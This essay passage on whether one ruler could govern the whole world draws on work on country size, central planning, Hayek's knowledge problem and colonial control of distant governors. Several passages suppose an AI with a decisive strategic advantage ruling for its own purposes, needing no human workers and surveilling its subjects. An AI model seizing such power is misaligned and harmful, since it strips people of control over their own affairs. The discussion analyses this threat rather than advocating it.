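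Real borders may not be the best ones. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, consider what happens if majorities decide the borders. With no risk of war, the number of countries is about √(ga/2k), which in the example is seven instead of the best number, five. People near a border pay the same taxes as everyone else for a government that suits them less, and when they vote to break away, they ignore the higher taxes this imposes on people near the old capital.

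In the 1996 model, a risk of war makes countries larger because a large country can defend itself at a lower cost per person. A world state would have no foreign enemies to hold it together, but in the model it would also spend nothing on defence. However, Alesina and Spolaore assume that citizens of the same country never fight one another, so the model leaves out rebellion, which could be a world ruler's largest cost.

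The economist David Friedman, who reviewed Alesina and Spolaore's book *The Size of Nations* for the Independent Institute, doubts that large countries are cheaper to run. He points out that even a small nation is as big as a large firm and has similar administrative problems. The book's figures give only limited support to the assumption that size saves money. Larger countries spend a smaller share of their income on government overall, but they don't spend significantly less on defence, where one would most expect a saving. They do spend less on schools, where size should matter less because even a small country has many of them. If Friedman is right, the benefits of size may run out well before a country covers the world.

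### A ruler who ignores what people want

Subjects bear the cost of distance, and a dictator may not care about it. If the ruler ignores it completely, the only cost left in the model is *Nk*, which is lowest with one country, however cheap governments are. In the example, merging the five countries into one would save the ruler 4 and cost the subjects 20.

Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, shows the same thing with three regions. A ruler who can take everything people earn gets more from one state than three separate rulers would get between them, because one state pays the fixed costs of government only once. Real dictators usually need some people's support. If this ruler needs the support of only a third of the population, he can give the central region the government it wants and ignore the other two. More generally, Spolaore reports that rulers who need the support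 of less than half the population prefer countries larger than the best size. Smaller countries become more attractive to rulers as the number of people they have to please grows.

In his review, Friedman makes the good reply that a dictator may have to worry about assassins as well as supporters, since anyone unhappy enough can become an assassin. If he must keep every subject's contentment above some minimum, the model predicts countries as small as voters would choose. Friedman also notes that a dictator must compete with other dictators for land.

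An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to compete with other dictators for land. If it also needed no human workers or soldiers, the model would favour a single state. Friedman's reply would apply only if the AI's subjects could still threaten it, and even then it might watch them more closely instead of making them happier.

### Cheaper administrators

AI could also change the cost of administration while humans are still in charge. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) starts from a distinction that the Covid-19 pandemic made obvious, between people who could do their jobs from home over the internet and people who had to be physically present to look after things. The first group included many who guide decisions in large organisations. Generative AI could in principle learn to do any job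 that can be done remotely, because such jobs consist of receiving and sending digital information.

Earlier inventions had nearly the opposite effect. Motors replaced muscles, and electric circuits carried information over long distances, which made people who could process that information more useful. Large organisations employed many more of them, and Myerson thinks this growing educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend by cutting the wages that companies and governments pay for administration, which could lead to larger organisations directed by fewer people. Myerson describes all current predictions about AI's social effects, including his own, as informed speculation.

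Under Williamson's model, the effect could be large. In the earlier example, supervisors add less than 18% to the wages of the workers at the bottom. If AI did the supervisors' work for free, but still lost 10% of the intention at each layer, the most profitable firm would grow from 275 million workers to 9.6 billion, more than the Earth's population. The model is too sensitive for the exact figure to mean much, but the increase shows how much a modest saving on administration can matter when control loss is the only limit on a firm's size. If AI supervisors also passed on orders more accurately than people do, the limit would rise further.

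Coase gave a reason to doubt that cheaper administration always favours large organisations. He expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger, but added in a note that most inventions also make markets cheaper to use. If the telephone helped buyers and sellers more than it helped managers, firms would shrink. AI could shrink firms in the same way, by finding suppliers and negotiating contracts at almost no cost. That would limit the growth of companies but might help a world ruler, who could tax many small firms without managing them.

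## Whether one centre can know enough to direct an economy

Even if every order arrived intact, a ruler who wanted to direct production would have to decide how much steel to make, which mills should make it and who should get it, then do the same for millions of other goods. Critics of central planning have given two reasons, often confused, to think nobody could do this well: the calculation is too big to carry out, and the planner can never gather the facts it needs. Faster computers help only with the first problem.

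### Planning as a calculation

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the socialist calculation debate in 1920. Suppose a planner can build a bridge with a lot of steel and little labour, or with little steel and a lot of labour. To pick the cheaper design, the planner has to know what the steel and the workers would be worth elsewhere. A private builder would look at prices. Mises argued that machines and raw materials have genuine prices only if private owners buy and sell them, so a state that owned everything could not tell which design was cheaper.

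The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself. Managers of state firms would take these prices as given and decide what to buy and how much to make. The board would raise the price of a good that ran short and lower it if unsold stock piled up. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) points out that the debate already had the structure of an algorithm, in which someone observes the economy, applies a rule and adjusts.

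The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to calculate such prices directly. His method, linear programming, finds the most valuable set of outputs that the available resources allow. Suppose a workshop has 90 hours of machine time and 90 kilograms of cloth. A sheet takes one hour and two kilograms, a coat takes two hours and one kilogram, and the planner values each at 3 points. The best plan is 30 sheets and 30 coats, worth 180 points. One more hour of machine time would raise the best total by 1 point, as would one more kilogram of cloth, so each has a "shadow price" of 1 point. The planner can therefore work out what an hour of machine time is worth without a market for it.

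This answers Mises only if the planner already knows everything else in the example. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi 2012) sets out what Kantorovich's method requires. The planner must put a value on every product, or the method cannot be used to choose between sheets and coats. The planner must also know what resources exist and every way of turning them into goods. Production must have constant returns, so that the ten-thousandth coat takes the same materials as the first. Even then, the planner needs an immense amount of computing time.

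### A thousand years for one plan

Shalizi's estimate of the computing time starts from the best guarantee that mathematicians had for linear programming in 2012. With *n* variables, *m* constraints and an acceptable error of ε, the number of arithmetic steps is proportional to:

(m+n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows along with the number of variables, the time grows as n^3.5.

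The Soviet Union had 12 million different products in 1983, down to types of ball bearing and sizes of brown shoe, according to a count Shalizi takes from the economist Alec Nove. Good commercial software could already solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two different goods. With a thousand locations, the problem has 12 billion variables and takes about 30 billion times as long to solve, so computing one plan would take about a thousand years.

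A planner for the whole world would probably need many more locations. The table extends Shalizi's one-second starting point to a million locations and adds two hypothetical methods whose computing time grows more slowly.

| Computing time grows as | Time with a thousand locations | Time with a million locations |
|---|---|---|
| n^3.5 | 1,000 years | 32 trillion years |
| n^2.5 | 1 year | 32 million years |
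| n | 17 minutes | 12 days |

Lange's scheme does not avoid this problem because, as far as Shalizi knew, finding the best prices takes as much computing as finding the best plan. Accepting a slightly worse plan does not help much either, because the amount of computing required depends on the permitted error only through a logarithm.

If a thousand computers each planned one part of the economy and ignored the rest, each planning problem might be small enough to solve. But the plans would clash, because every part needs workers and materials. Shalizi remarks that each computer would then be very much like a firm, and the clashes very much like the "anarchy of the market" that planners hoped to abolish. The computers could settle their claims by trading, but then the economy would be a market. That defeats the case for central planning, but not necessarily the case for a world ruler, who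 could own all the computers and still let them trade.

Some supporters of planning think there is a much faster method. In 1990 the computer scientist Paul Cockshott published an algorithm whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of goods. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, objected that it solves an easier problem than Kantorovich's, which was to choose what to produce and which recipes to use. Cockshott's algorithm starts from a finished list of what to produce, assumes one fixed recipe for each product, and adds up the materials needed. A planner would have to repeat this calculation many times to find a good plan, so doing it quickly leaves most of the work undone.

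Shalizi doesn't think planning is impossible in principle. In the same reply he accepts that Kantorovich's method works when the planner has good data, a clear goal and a small enough problem, and that it will handle larger problems as computing power grows. He adds that there are easier ways to steer an economy, such as having a central bank set a few important prices and let everyone else respond.

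### What the algorithm of November 2026 changes

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which its AI had found. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method already solved linear programmes in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But its number of steps also rises with the length of the numbers. If a planner measures the cloth in a coat to ten decimal places instead of two, the guaranteed maximum number of steps goes up. With a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are.

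Nearly all the computing time in Shalizi's formula comes from the number of goods, not the length of the numbers. Cutting the permitted error from one part in a thousand to one part in a million only doubles the time. A strongly polynomial algorithm's running time can still grow as any fixed power of the number of goods. One that took n^10 steps for n goods would qualify, but it would be far too slow for planning. So the existence of a strongly polynomial algorithm doesn't by itself shorten the thousand years.

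It does make the estimate of a thousand years less secure. Shalizi wrote in 2012 that nobody had good reason to expect methods much faster than the ones he described. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists the algorithm among several results on linear programming and related problems, and describes major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics. A planner with an AI that good at mathematics could use it to work on the planning problem. The table shows that lowering the power from 3.5 to 2.5 would cut the thousand years to one.

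Shalizi's other mathematical obstacle remains. Linear programming assumes constant returns, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew even if the plane is nearly empty, and programmers have to write a piece of software before anyone can copy it. Once a plan includes fixed costs like these, no known general method finds the best answer quickly. In practice, people often find good answers, at least for problems of modest size. The argument from calculation is therefore about which problems are too big to solve for now, and AI keeps raising that limit.

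### Facts that the planner doesn't have

Hayek's objection, from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), would hold even if the computer were infinitely fast. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) breaks the argument into five parts. The facts needed to allocate resources are scattered among many people. Much of what these people know concerns a particular time and place, and they often can't put it into words. Conditions keep changing, so the centre has to respond to changes as well as collect facts. Prices let people make compatible decisions without an overview of the economy. Prices do this only where there is competition and people can own property.

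Hayek used tin to illustrate how prices work. If a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. People then use less tin, and some switch to other materials, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarce. To get the same result, a planner would have to find out how badly each user needed tin and what each could use instead.

The facts in Hayek's argument are hard to collect for three reasons. Some are known only locally. A shipper may make a living from knowing which vessels are about to sail half empty. A planner could learn this too if the ships reported their cargoes, but the information is worth little after they have sailed. Tacit knowledge is harder to collect because the people who have it cannot fully put it into words. A machinist may hear that a lathe is about to jam without being able to describe the sound, though a planner could put a microphone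 beside the lathe. Other facts don't exist until people compete. Nobody, including the manager, knows how cheaply a factory can make shoes until a rival starts taking its customers and the manager has to look for savings. No instrument can record those savings before someone has a reason to look for them.

Hayek's problem would exist even if everybody were honest and eager to help. Gogoll stresses that this separates it from the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting people you can't fully watch to serve your aims. In that problem, the subordinate has the information and a reason to hide it.

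Soviet planners had both problems. *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes how they tried to match supplies to uses with balance sheets and manual calculation. It also mentions a researcher who spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% building models. Much of the data was also false. A factory manager who admitted to spare capacity could expect a higher target the next year, so it was safer to understate what the factory could make and overstate what it needed. Large numbers of random errors partly cancel out, but these errors were all biased in the same direction. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to the planner.

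Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, describes the pressure on these managers. Failure could end their careers, and under Stalin their lives, while success could bring a bonus or a move to Moscow. If the target was a number of products, a manager did better to make ten million bad ones than slightly fewer good ones. In the review's reading of the novel, however, the main problem was allocation rather than bad incentives, because even a perfectly good factory depended on planners to send the right things to the right places. This is limited evidence for Mises and Hayek, because the planners had little computing power and had to rely on what managers chose to report, whereas a modern planner could measure a good deal directly.

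### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection by turning tacit and local knowledge into data that can be sent to headquarters, and by letting headquarters process far more data. They analyse both effects with a model of who should own a business's assets.

A café chain might have a headquarters and two cafés, each with its own manager. All three can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the earnings. Each wants to put in more effort if it will improve their share, which depends partly on what they could earn if the others walked away. Ownership matters because a manager who owns the café can still run it alone.

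The model divides the earnings by the Shapley value, which supposes that the three people join the business one at a time and that each receives whatever the business gains when he or she arrives. Each person's share is the average of these amounts over all six possible orders. In three of the orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone, because the two managers can't do anything together without headquarters. In one, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager does, and in the other two, the manager arrives last.

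Two numbers then decide who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier λ measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 2, it is worth twice as much. Local autonomy α is the fraction of the value of that effort which the manager could get without headquarters, from 0 to 1. Count the value of a little extra effort, with headquarters and one café, as 1. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's reward for this effort includes λ/6 from the order in which he joins headquarters second, and nothing from working alone. If he owns his café, it includes 1/6 and α/2. His reward for arriving last is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives him the stronger incentive when λ/6 is more than 1/6 + α/2, and it always gives headquarters a stronger one. This leads to Proposition 1:

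Central ownership produces more if λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get half the value alone, coordination has to make effort at least two and a half times as valuable to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better when λ is lower.

The next step adds Hayek's local knowledge by assuming that a café is useless to anyone without its manager's knowledge, which the manager can't pass on. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is present, the other café adds nothing, so λ no longer adds to that manager's incentive. Headquarters gains nothing from owning the buildings, while the managers lose the option of working alone. It follows that when local knowledge can't be transferred, the managers should own the assets, whatever the value of λ (Proposition 2).

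If AI can record what the manager knows, the knowledge and the café can go to headquarters together, and Proposition 1 applies again. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that AI makes the knowledge transferable.

But headquarters may have more information than it can handle. The last step therefore allows *N* managers and supposes that headquarters can process only *K* of their assets at a time. Coordination increases the value of those *K* and does nothing for the rest. Proposition 3 says that, if the managers are alike, central ownership produces more when:

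λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

If there are 100 managers who could each get half the value alone, the expression in the larger brackets is 1.51. λ must then exceed about 1.5 if headquarters can process all 100 assets, about 3.0 if it can process 50, and about 15 if it can process only 10.

Size hardly matters in this formula as long as capacity keeps up. With a billion assets and the ability to process all of them, the threshold is still 1.5, so in this formula Hayek's argument does not set a maximum size for a planned economy. But *K* only counts assets, and the formula leaves out the resources needed to raise it. If coordinating assets means solving something like Kantorovich's problem, doubling *K* would take about eleven times the computing at Shalizi's rate of n^3.5. AI would probably also add to the number of assets and ways of using them, so headquarters might need more capacity just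 to keep up.

In the model, local ownership's only advantage is that it motivates the managers. If AI did their jobs just as well, and worked equally hard whoever owned the café, that advantage would disappear.

### The evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find the clearest evidence in retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The shop managers' job was to carry out the plan. In 1987 Walmart began to link its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, so that staff there could see the sales of each item as they happened. By 1991 its system was generating restocking orders for individual stores, and managers at headquarters chose what each store would sell.

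American retailing also became more concentrated. The four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research finding that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

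The two companies are good evidence that headquarters can take over decisions that once needed someone on the spot. The figures on concentration are much weaker evidence, because a large firm may leave many decisions to its branches, and chains can grow for other reasons, such as cheaper supplies. All this evidence dates from before AI could do most office work, so it may understate what headquarters could do now.

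Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions might stay local. People may remain better at reading a face or dealing with a rare case on which there is little data. A local AI system may have to act before a message can reach the centre and return. No contract can cover everything, even between machines, so someone on the spot may need authority to deal with surprises. The law or people's preferences may also keep humans as judges and pilots. They add that knowledge can also flow outwards. If AI lets headquarters send its expertise to the branches, a branch may manage without headquarters.

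They nonetheless expect the exceptions to shrink as AI improves, which seems right for the exceptions based on human advantages. The legal exceptions depend on someone who can enforce the law, and a world ruler could repeal it.

### What gets lost on the way to the centre

Even a vast amount of data can leave out what matters. Anyone who summarises a complicated situation has to drop most of the details, and other people soon learn which ones. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into the bad to lift it into a higher grade, and profited at the farmers' expense. AI can use many more categories than a grain inspector, but it still has to leave out some details. Statistical models also tend to do well on common cases at the expense of rare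 ones, and may give no warning when a case is new.

Officials can deceive an AI too. China's leaders have judged provincial officials partly by local economic growth, and officials have responded by manipulating the figures. If the leaders asked an AI to read every local document and assess each official, the officials could have their staff write documents designed to earn a good assessment. The leaders could have the AI check the reports against satellite images and electricity use, but the officials would look for ways around that too. It is hard to predict who would win. AI might well leave the centre better informed than it is today, but there is no good reason to assume it would end the deception.

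Repression also creates gaps in the data, because a government that punishes every protest has few protests from which an AI could learn to predict the next one.

An AI with perfect information would still have to decide what to aim for. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board divided scarce materials between the armed forces and civilians. It could calculate how many cars the country would give up for each tank, but no calculation could settle whether a tank was worth that many cars. Officials make choices like this at every level of government and often work out what they want while making them, whereas an optimiser needs someone to fix the relative weights of its goals beforehand.

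This is a serious objection to the hope that AI could run a government fairly on behalf of people who disagree, but a weaker one to an AI that rules for its own purposes. If the AI had a single measurable goal, such as building as many computers as possible, that goal would supply the weights, and the AI could use them to derive shadow prices for steel, land and everything else. An AI with several vague goals would face more of the difficulty that humans have in weighing one goal against another.

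### If the prices disappear

Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, has argued that AI could do better than prices by predicting who wants each good and who can make it at what cost. The economist Craig Pirrong replied in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. He accepts that an AI might use his income and past purchases to predict which car he would buy. But he thinks the way he weighs leisure against money would be much harder to predict, because it is private and may change from day to day. Production is also hard to predict, in his view, because machines break and workers discover better ways to use them that they can't fully describe. Firms already spend a lot on accounting systems and pay schemes to draw information out of their own employees, and Pirrong doubts that an AI could get it easily.

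He also argues that AI can't keep up with such changes because it is limited to its training data. This is the weakest part of his case, since an AI system can read current sales and sensor data without retraining, as Walmart's much simpler system did in 1991.

His best argument concerns prices. Sandbu's AI would learn what people want by studying a vast number of transactions. But if the AI decided who got what, those transactions would stop, and it would lose the data it relied on. Walmart avoids this problem when it plans its shelves centrally, because its customers can shop elsewhere and its suppliers can sell to others, so it can still learn from prices outside the firm. A country that plans its whole economy can still look at prices abroad. A world planner would have no outside prices to look at, and this is one of the few ways in which the knowledge problem gets worse because the planner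 governs the whole world.

The planner could get around this by keeping some markets, as Pirrong's own example of electricity suggests. In parts of the United States, a central operator collects offers from power producers and bids from buyers, sometimes for periods as short as five minutes, and a computer works out which plants should run. Pirrong sees a strong resemblance to Lange's scheme. The operator does the calculation centrally, including fixed costs, but gets the facts from bidders who have money at stake. A world ruler could run such auctions for everything, but the bidders would need real freedom to gain or lose by their bids, and to that extent the ruler would not be directing them.

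How much the lack of prices would matter also depends on whose wants the ruler cares about. An AI that employed no people and served no customers would not need to know how anyone values leisure. It would still have to find out which machines wear out and which new methods work. It could run experiments, and perhaps set teams of its own machines to compete, but it would have to use resources on the trials before it knew the results.

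### A simulated contest between planner and market

Fernández Salguero's 2026 study puts a planner and two markets into the same artificial economies and measures how badly each does. Each economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner sees demand with some error, works out what every sector must produce to meet it, and puts essential goods first. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. The "meta-market" works the same way but has more protection against shortages and steadier prices. A loss score combines eleven kinds of failure, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution.

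The planner performed best in every economy. Its average loss in the main runs was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the meta-market and 0.31 for the ordinary market. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, while the meta-market left 67% unmet.

Fernández Salguero warns that these results don't show that planning is better, and the flaws he lists are severe. He assigned firms to sectors at random, which left 41% of sectors in a typical economy without a firm, and no new firm could enter them. The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, whatever the planner does. The planner also has an explicit rule to supply essential goods, which count heavily in the score, and the markets have no such rule.

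As a test of Hayek's argument, the contest's most serious flaw is that the planner is given each sector's capacity and the full table of what each sector needs from every other. Its estimates of demand were also off by only about 3%. It therefore starts with most of the knowledge that Hayek said no planner could have. The remaining task is close to the adding-up that Shalizi considered the easy part of planning, and the computer did it for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. The contest is some evidence that adding up is no longer an obstacle, but almost no evidence that a planner could get the facts.

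### Which rulers need to know all this

Hayek's argument is about directing production, but a ruler who wants to remake society in detail needs knowledge that is just as local and tacit, such as who trusts whom in a village and what people mean by their jokes. No prices exist to summarise this knowledge. A ruler who only wants to prevent rivals can do without most of it, but opponents will try to hide the part the ruler does need. This is closer to the problem Soviet planners had with managers who lied to them than to the one Hayek described.

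Lying officials can also mislead a ruler who takes goods directly, because such a ruler has to know how much there is to take. In Mao's China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests and the state took grain based on their figures. Tens of millions of people starved, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

That famine shows that a ruler can survive ignorance that kills the ruler's subjects. The Soviet Union also planned its economy badly for some sixty years, yet it maintained one of the world's two strongest armed forces and thousands of nuclear weapons. It had to keep up with richer rivals, whereas a world ruler would not, and so could waste much more and still stay in power.

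## Distance, delay and the control of far-off subordinates

An accurate report can still mislead a ruler if it takes too long to arrive. By the time news of a revolt has reached the capital and an order has come back, the rebels may hold three more towns. A ruler can direct an event only if the report can reach him and his order can get back before the event is over. Otherwise a subordinate on the spot has to decide. That subordinate needs soldiers and money, and the ruler learns how they were used months later, mostly from the subordinate himself. People who make this argument conclude that distant provinces eventually govern themselves.

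If relay riders cover 200 kilometres a day and a province lies 3,000 kilometres away, a report and its answer take 30 days, even if the ruler decides at once. That is quick enough to plan a road or a spring campaign, but a riot will be over long before the order arrives. The ruler therefore has to delegate urgent decisions to a governor. It is less certain that delegation leads to drift from the ruler's aims, because a governor may do exactly what the ruler would have wanted.

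### How long messages took

Large empires put great effort into sending messages quickly. The historian Daniel Headrick describes Rome's relay stations for couriers carrying government messages, and similar networks in China and the Mongol empire. The Incas built 40,000 kilometres of footpaths for their runners.

Messages by sea could take far longer. Hill reports in *The Agency Problem of Empire*, a draft paper on how Britain controlled its colonial governors, that before steamships a letter to India and its answer could take two years because ships depended on the winds and seasons. In *Communicating Empire*, Fletcher (2012) reports that in the nineteenth century letters from London to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, took about a month and telegrams about four hours. The table combines their figures and excludes the time people needed to think.

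| Route | Means | Message and answer |
|---|---|---|
| London to India | Sailing ship | Up to 2 years |
| London to the Cape | Mail ship, 1857 | 88 days |
| London to Ceylon | Letter | 2 months |
| Calcutta to Bombay | Post, 1854 | 20 days |
| London to Ceylon | Telegram | 8 hours |

### Governors who acted first and reported later

Fletcher describes how the governor of Ceylon acted first and then reported to London, which approved or rebuked him, although a minister there formally controlled every decision. Standing rules let the governor deal with fines and marriage licences himself but required him to ask before declaring war. Such rules work only if the people who write them foresee what will happen and the governor reports honestly.

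Sir Bartle Frere, who governed the Cape, did not report honestly. In 1878 he wanted a war with the neighbouring Zulu kingdom. According to Hill, he and another official, Theophilus Shepstone, told London that the Zulu king had a large standing army and was about to attack the colony of Natal. In fact the king had made no threats, and his army was a militia that he called up in emergencies. The war began in January 1879, cost Britain £4.9 million and killed thousands of people, most of them Zulu. London recalled both men when it was over. Faster mail would have given London more time to check the reports, but it would not have prevented the war on its own, since the same two men would still have written them.

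Rulers found several ways to discourage this. Some moved governors to new posts before they could build a following, or kept their families at court as hostages. Trading companies more often used money. The Royal African Company, which shipped slaves from West Africa, made each agent find guarantors who promised to pay, often as much as ten times his annual salary, if he cheated. The Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in Canada, tried oaths, bonds, high salaries and cargo searches. Eventually it hired almost all its staff from the Orkney Islands, hoping a shared culture would keep them honest.

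The African company had less success, partly because so many of its agents died. Hardly any renewed their contracts after two or three years, so the promise of a long career did little to keep them honest. Rotating governors makes it harder for them to rebel, but it has a similar drawback, since a governor who will soon leave has less reason to care what happens to the province afterwards.

Inspectors need time to travel too. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) recount in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* that in the early United States the federal Land Office usually inspected its frontier branches only once a year, and that fraud was frequent. In 1851 the Treasury appointed eight appraisers to inspect the customs houses. Mastrorocco and Teso calculate that an appraiser in a typical district needed about 148 hours of non-stop travel on the railways of the time to visit every office and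 report to Washington. Department heads therefore relied heavily on hiring people they or their political friends trusted.

Even a faster way to send orders could weaken the ruler. After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, China's Tang emperors found the civil service too slow to carry military orders, so they sent them faster through palace eunuchs. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first and which waited. This gave them control over much of what he knew when he gave orders.

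### The Dutch East India Company and its servants

The Dutch East India Company had to run its trading empire in Asia by letters carried by sailing ship. Its merchants and officials, whom it called servants, had plenty of opportunities to trade for themselves at its expense.

Hill uses an example from the fur trade to explain how such a fraud could work. An agent uses the company's knives and beads to buy the best furs, then keeps them for himself. He sends home the same number of poor furs, which he has bought cheaply with his own goods, so the numbers in the accounts are correct. The directors see only that the furs sell badly, which might equally mean that the hunters had a bad year. The agent may repeat the fraud before they can ask him about it.

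The Dutch company restricted its servants' trading and controlled its shipping, and it was highly profitable until 1672. Hill, summarising a 1996 study by the sociologist Julia Adams, reports that competition from the English East India Company then eroded the directors' control over their servants. This was probably because servants who stole from the company needed buyers for the goods and ships to carry them, and a strong English rival made both easier to find.

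Hill calls the Dutch company largely irrelevant by the end of the seventeenth century, which is much too early. In *Agents with Principles*, Wezel and Ruef (2017) use records of more than half a million seafarers to examine how the company controlled its workers from 1700 to 1796. They find that monitoring reduced desertion as long as the company kept private trade subordinate to its chain of command. When it gave private trade priority, social ties among the men worked better. War in Europe and foreign competition also hurt the company, so its employees' dishonesty can't explain the whole decline.

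Delay therefore made theft easier, but the company still lasted for nearly two centuries. A world ruler would also have one advantage over the company, because dishonest subordinates could steal from the ruler and sell to one another but could not sell to a foreign company or hand their province to a foreign power.

### Did the telegraph tighten control?

If delay was the main reason subordinates drifted, the telegraph should have brought them back under control. Hill tests this with the salaries of British governors between 1864 and 1910. High pay can make a distant official fear dismissal, as it does the workers in Calvo and Wellisz's analysis, but the threat is weaker if dismissal comes late. Suppose a governor earns £500 a year more than he would in his next-best job and expects to serve for ten more years. If London dismisses him as soon as he misbehaves, he loses £5,000, ignoring interest.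 If the news and the dismissal take a year, he loses only £4,500. With a telegraph, London could pay him £50 a year less and he would still lose £4,500 if dismissed.

Hill found that salaries fell by about £34 when a cable connected a colony to London, but the margin of error runs from a cut of £93 to a rise of £25. Hill takes this as strong evidence that London did not use high pay to keep governors honest, but it is weaker than that because the £50 cut in the example falls well within the margin of error.

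In Hill's view, London relied instead on the settlers. They could watch the governor every day, so from 1848 London dealt with delay partly by giving colonies with many European settlers, starting with Nova Scotia, control over their domestic affairs. But governors began to take the settlers' side, arguing, for example, that colonists should not have to pay towards their own defence.

Fletcher's study of Ceylon also suggests that the telegraph changed less than one might expect. Telegrams made up less than an eighth of official correspondence, and the governor kept his legal right to act first and report later. Hamill (2010) finds that a new means of communication, such as the telegraph to India, at first mostly increases contact between people already in touch. Some officials disliked the speed. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* quotes a complaint by the senior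 official at the Foreign Office that the telegraph tempted people to give quick answers to questions that needed thought.

Officials might have saved telegrams for the most important decisions, so a low share of telegrams doesn't prove that they were unimportant. But in a banking crisis in 1884, the governor of Ceylon made a major decision without first consulting London by telegraph. On 3 May the Oriental Bank Corporation, whose notes circulated throughout Ceylon, stopped payments. The governor got the news by telegram at his hill residence and reached Colombo early on 5 May. Two other banks asked the government to back the failed bank's notes, worth 3.2 million rupees, with silver. He agreed, and trade was close to normal within five days.

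That same day he telegraphed London about the bank's failure but did not mention the promise to back its notes. He told London only on 10 May, explaining that even a few hours' delay would have been disastrous and that a telegram could not convey how dangerous the situation was. An official in London asked in the margin why he had concealed his plan. Fletcher suspects that the governor wanted to keep his independence. A telegram could have reached London in four hours, but officials there depended on the governor to raise the question.

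The telegraph could also bring the centre news that local officials would rather have kept quiet. In 1886 two merchants in Trincomalee, a port in eastern Ceylon, telegraphed the governor to complain that a local official was horsewhipping people while enforcing a ban on shop awnings. Letters to the governor normally had to go through his subordinates, so the merchants would have found it hard to reach him that way. The governor had his secretary ask the official for the facts and warn him against using unnecessary force.

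### Faster journeys to Washington

The best measurements of how distance affects control come from the United States. Mastrorocco and Teso compiled records of about 304,000 federal employees outside the Post Office from 1817 to 1905. They calculated travel times between Washington and every county as the railways spread.

Railways also made places richer, and a government has more reason to send tax collectors to a rich place. To separate this effect from that of faster travel to Washington, Mastrorocco and Teso compared counties that had gained similar amounts of local track and similar access to markets, but whose journeys to Washington had shortened by different amounts. They also found that faster journeys to other large cities did not bring in more federal officials.

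Faster journeys to Washington helped the US federal government extend its presence to more counties. Mastrorocco and Teso estimate that, if travel times had never improved, the share of counties with any federal employee would have been 14.5 percentage points lower in 1900, a reduction of about a quarter. The effect was strongest for jobs that were hard to supervise, and tax offices accounted for much of it. Staff in offices that were quicker to reach also stayed longer and were less likely to share a surname with a colleague, which suggests that the government depended less on personal connections when it could check people's work.

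These offices were also more likely to have managers of their own. Washington delegated more when it could supervise more easily, whereas according to the argument from delay, rulers delegate because they can't supervise.

The difference from Ceylon may be because a train can carry an inspector to check the books, while a telegram contains only what its sender chooses to write. But Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* (2024) reports that Mastrorocco and Teso found similar results for the telegraph, so faster messages seem to have helped as well. All these results concern where officials worked and how long they stayed, and don't directly measure how well the officials obeyed.

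### A ruler that thinks at machine speed

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 kilometres away, so a message and its reply take about 0.2 seconds, or slightly longer in practice because cables bend and equipment adds delays. This wait hardly matters to a human ruler.

Delay matters more to a mind that thinks faster. If an AI thought a million times faster than a human, a delay of 0.2 seconds would last about 2.3 days of its own time. That is still shorter than the 20 days that a letter from Calcutta to Bombay and its reply took in 1854, and far shorter than the year or more that officials in London once waited for an answer from Calcutta. The AI would have to think about 160 million times faster than a human for the delay to feel like a year.

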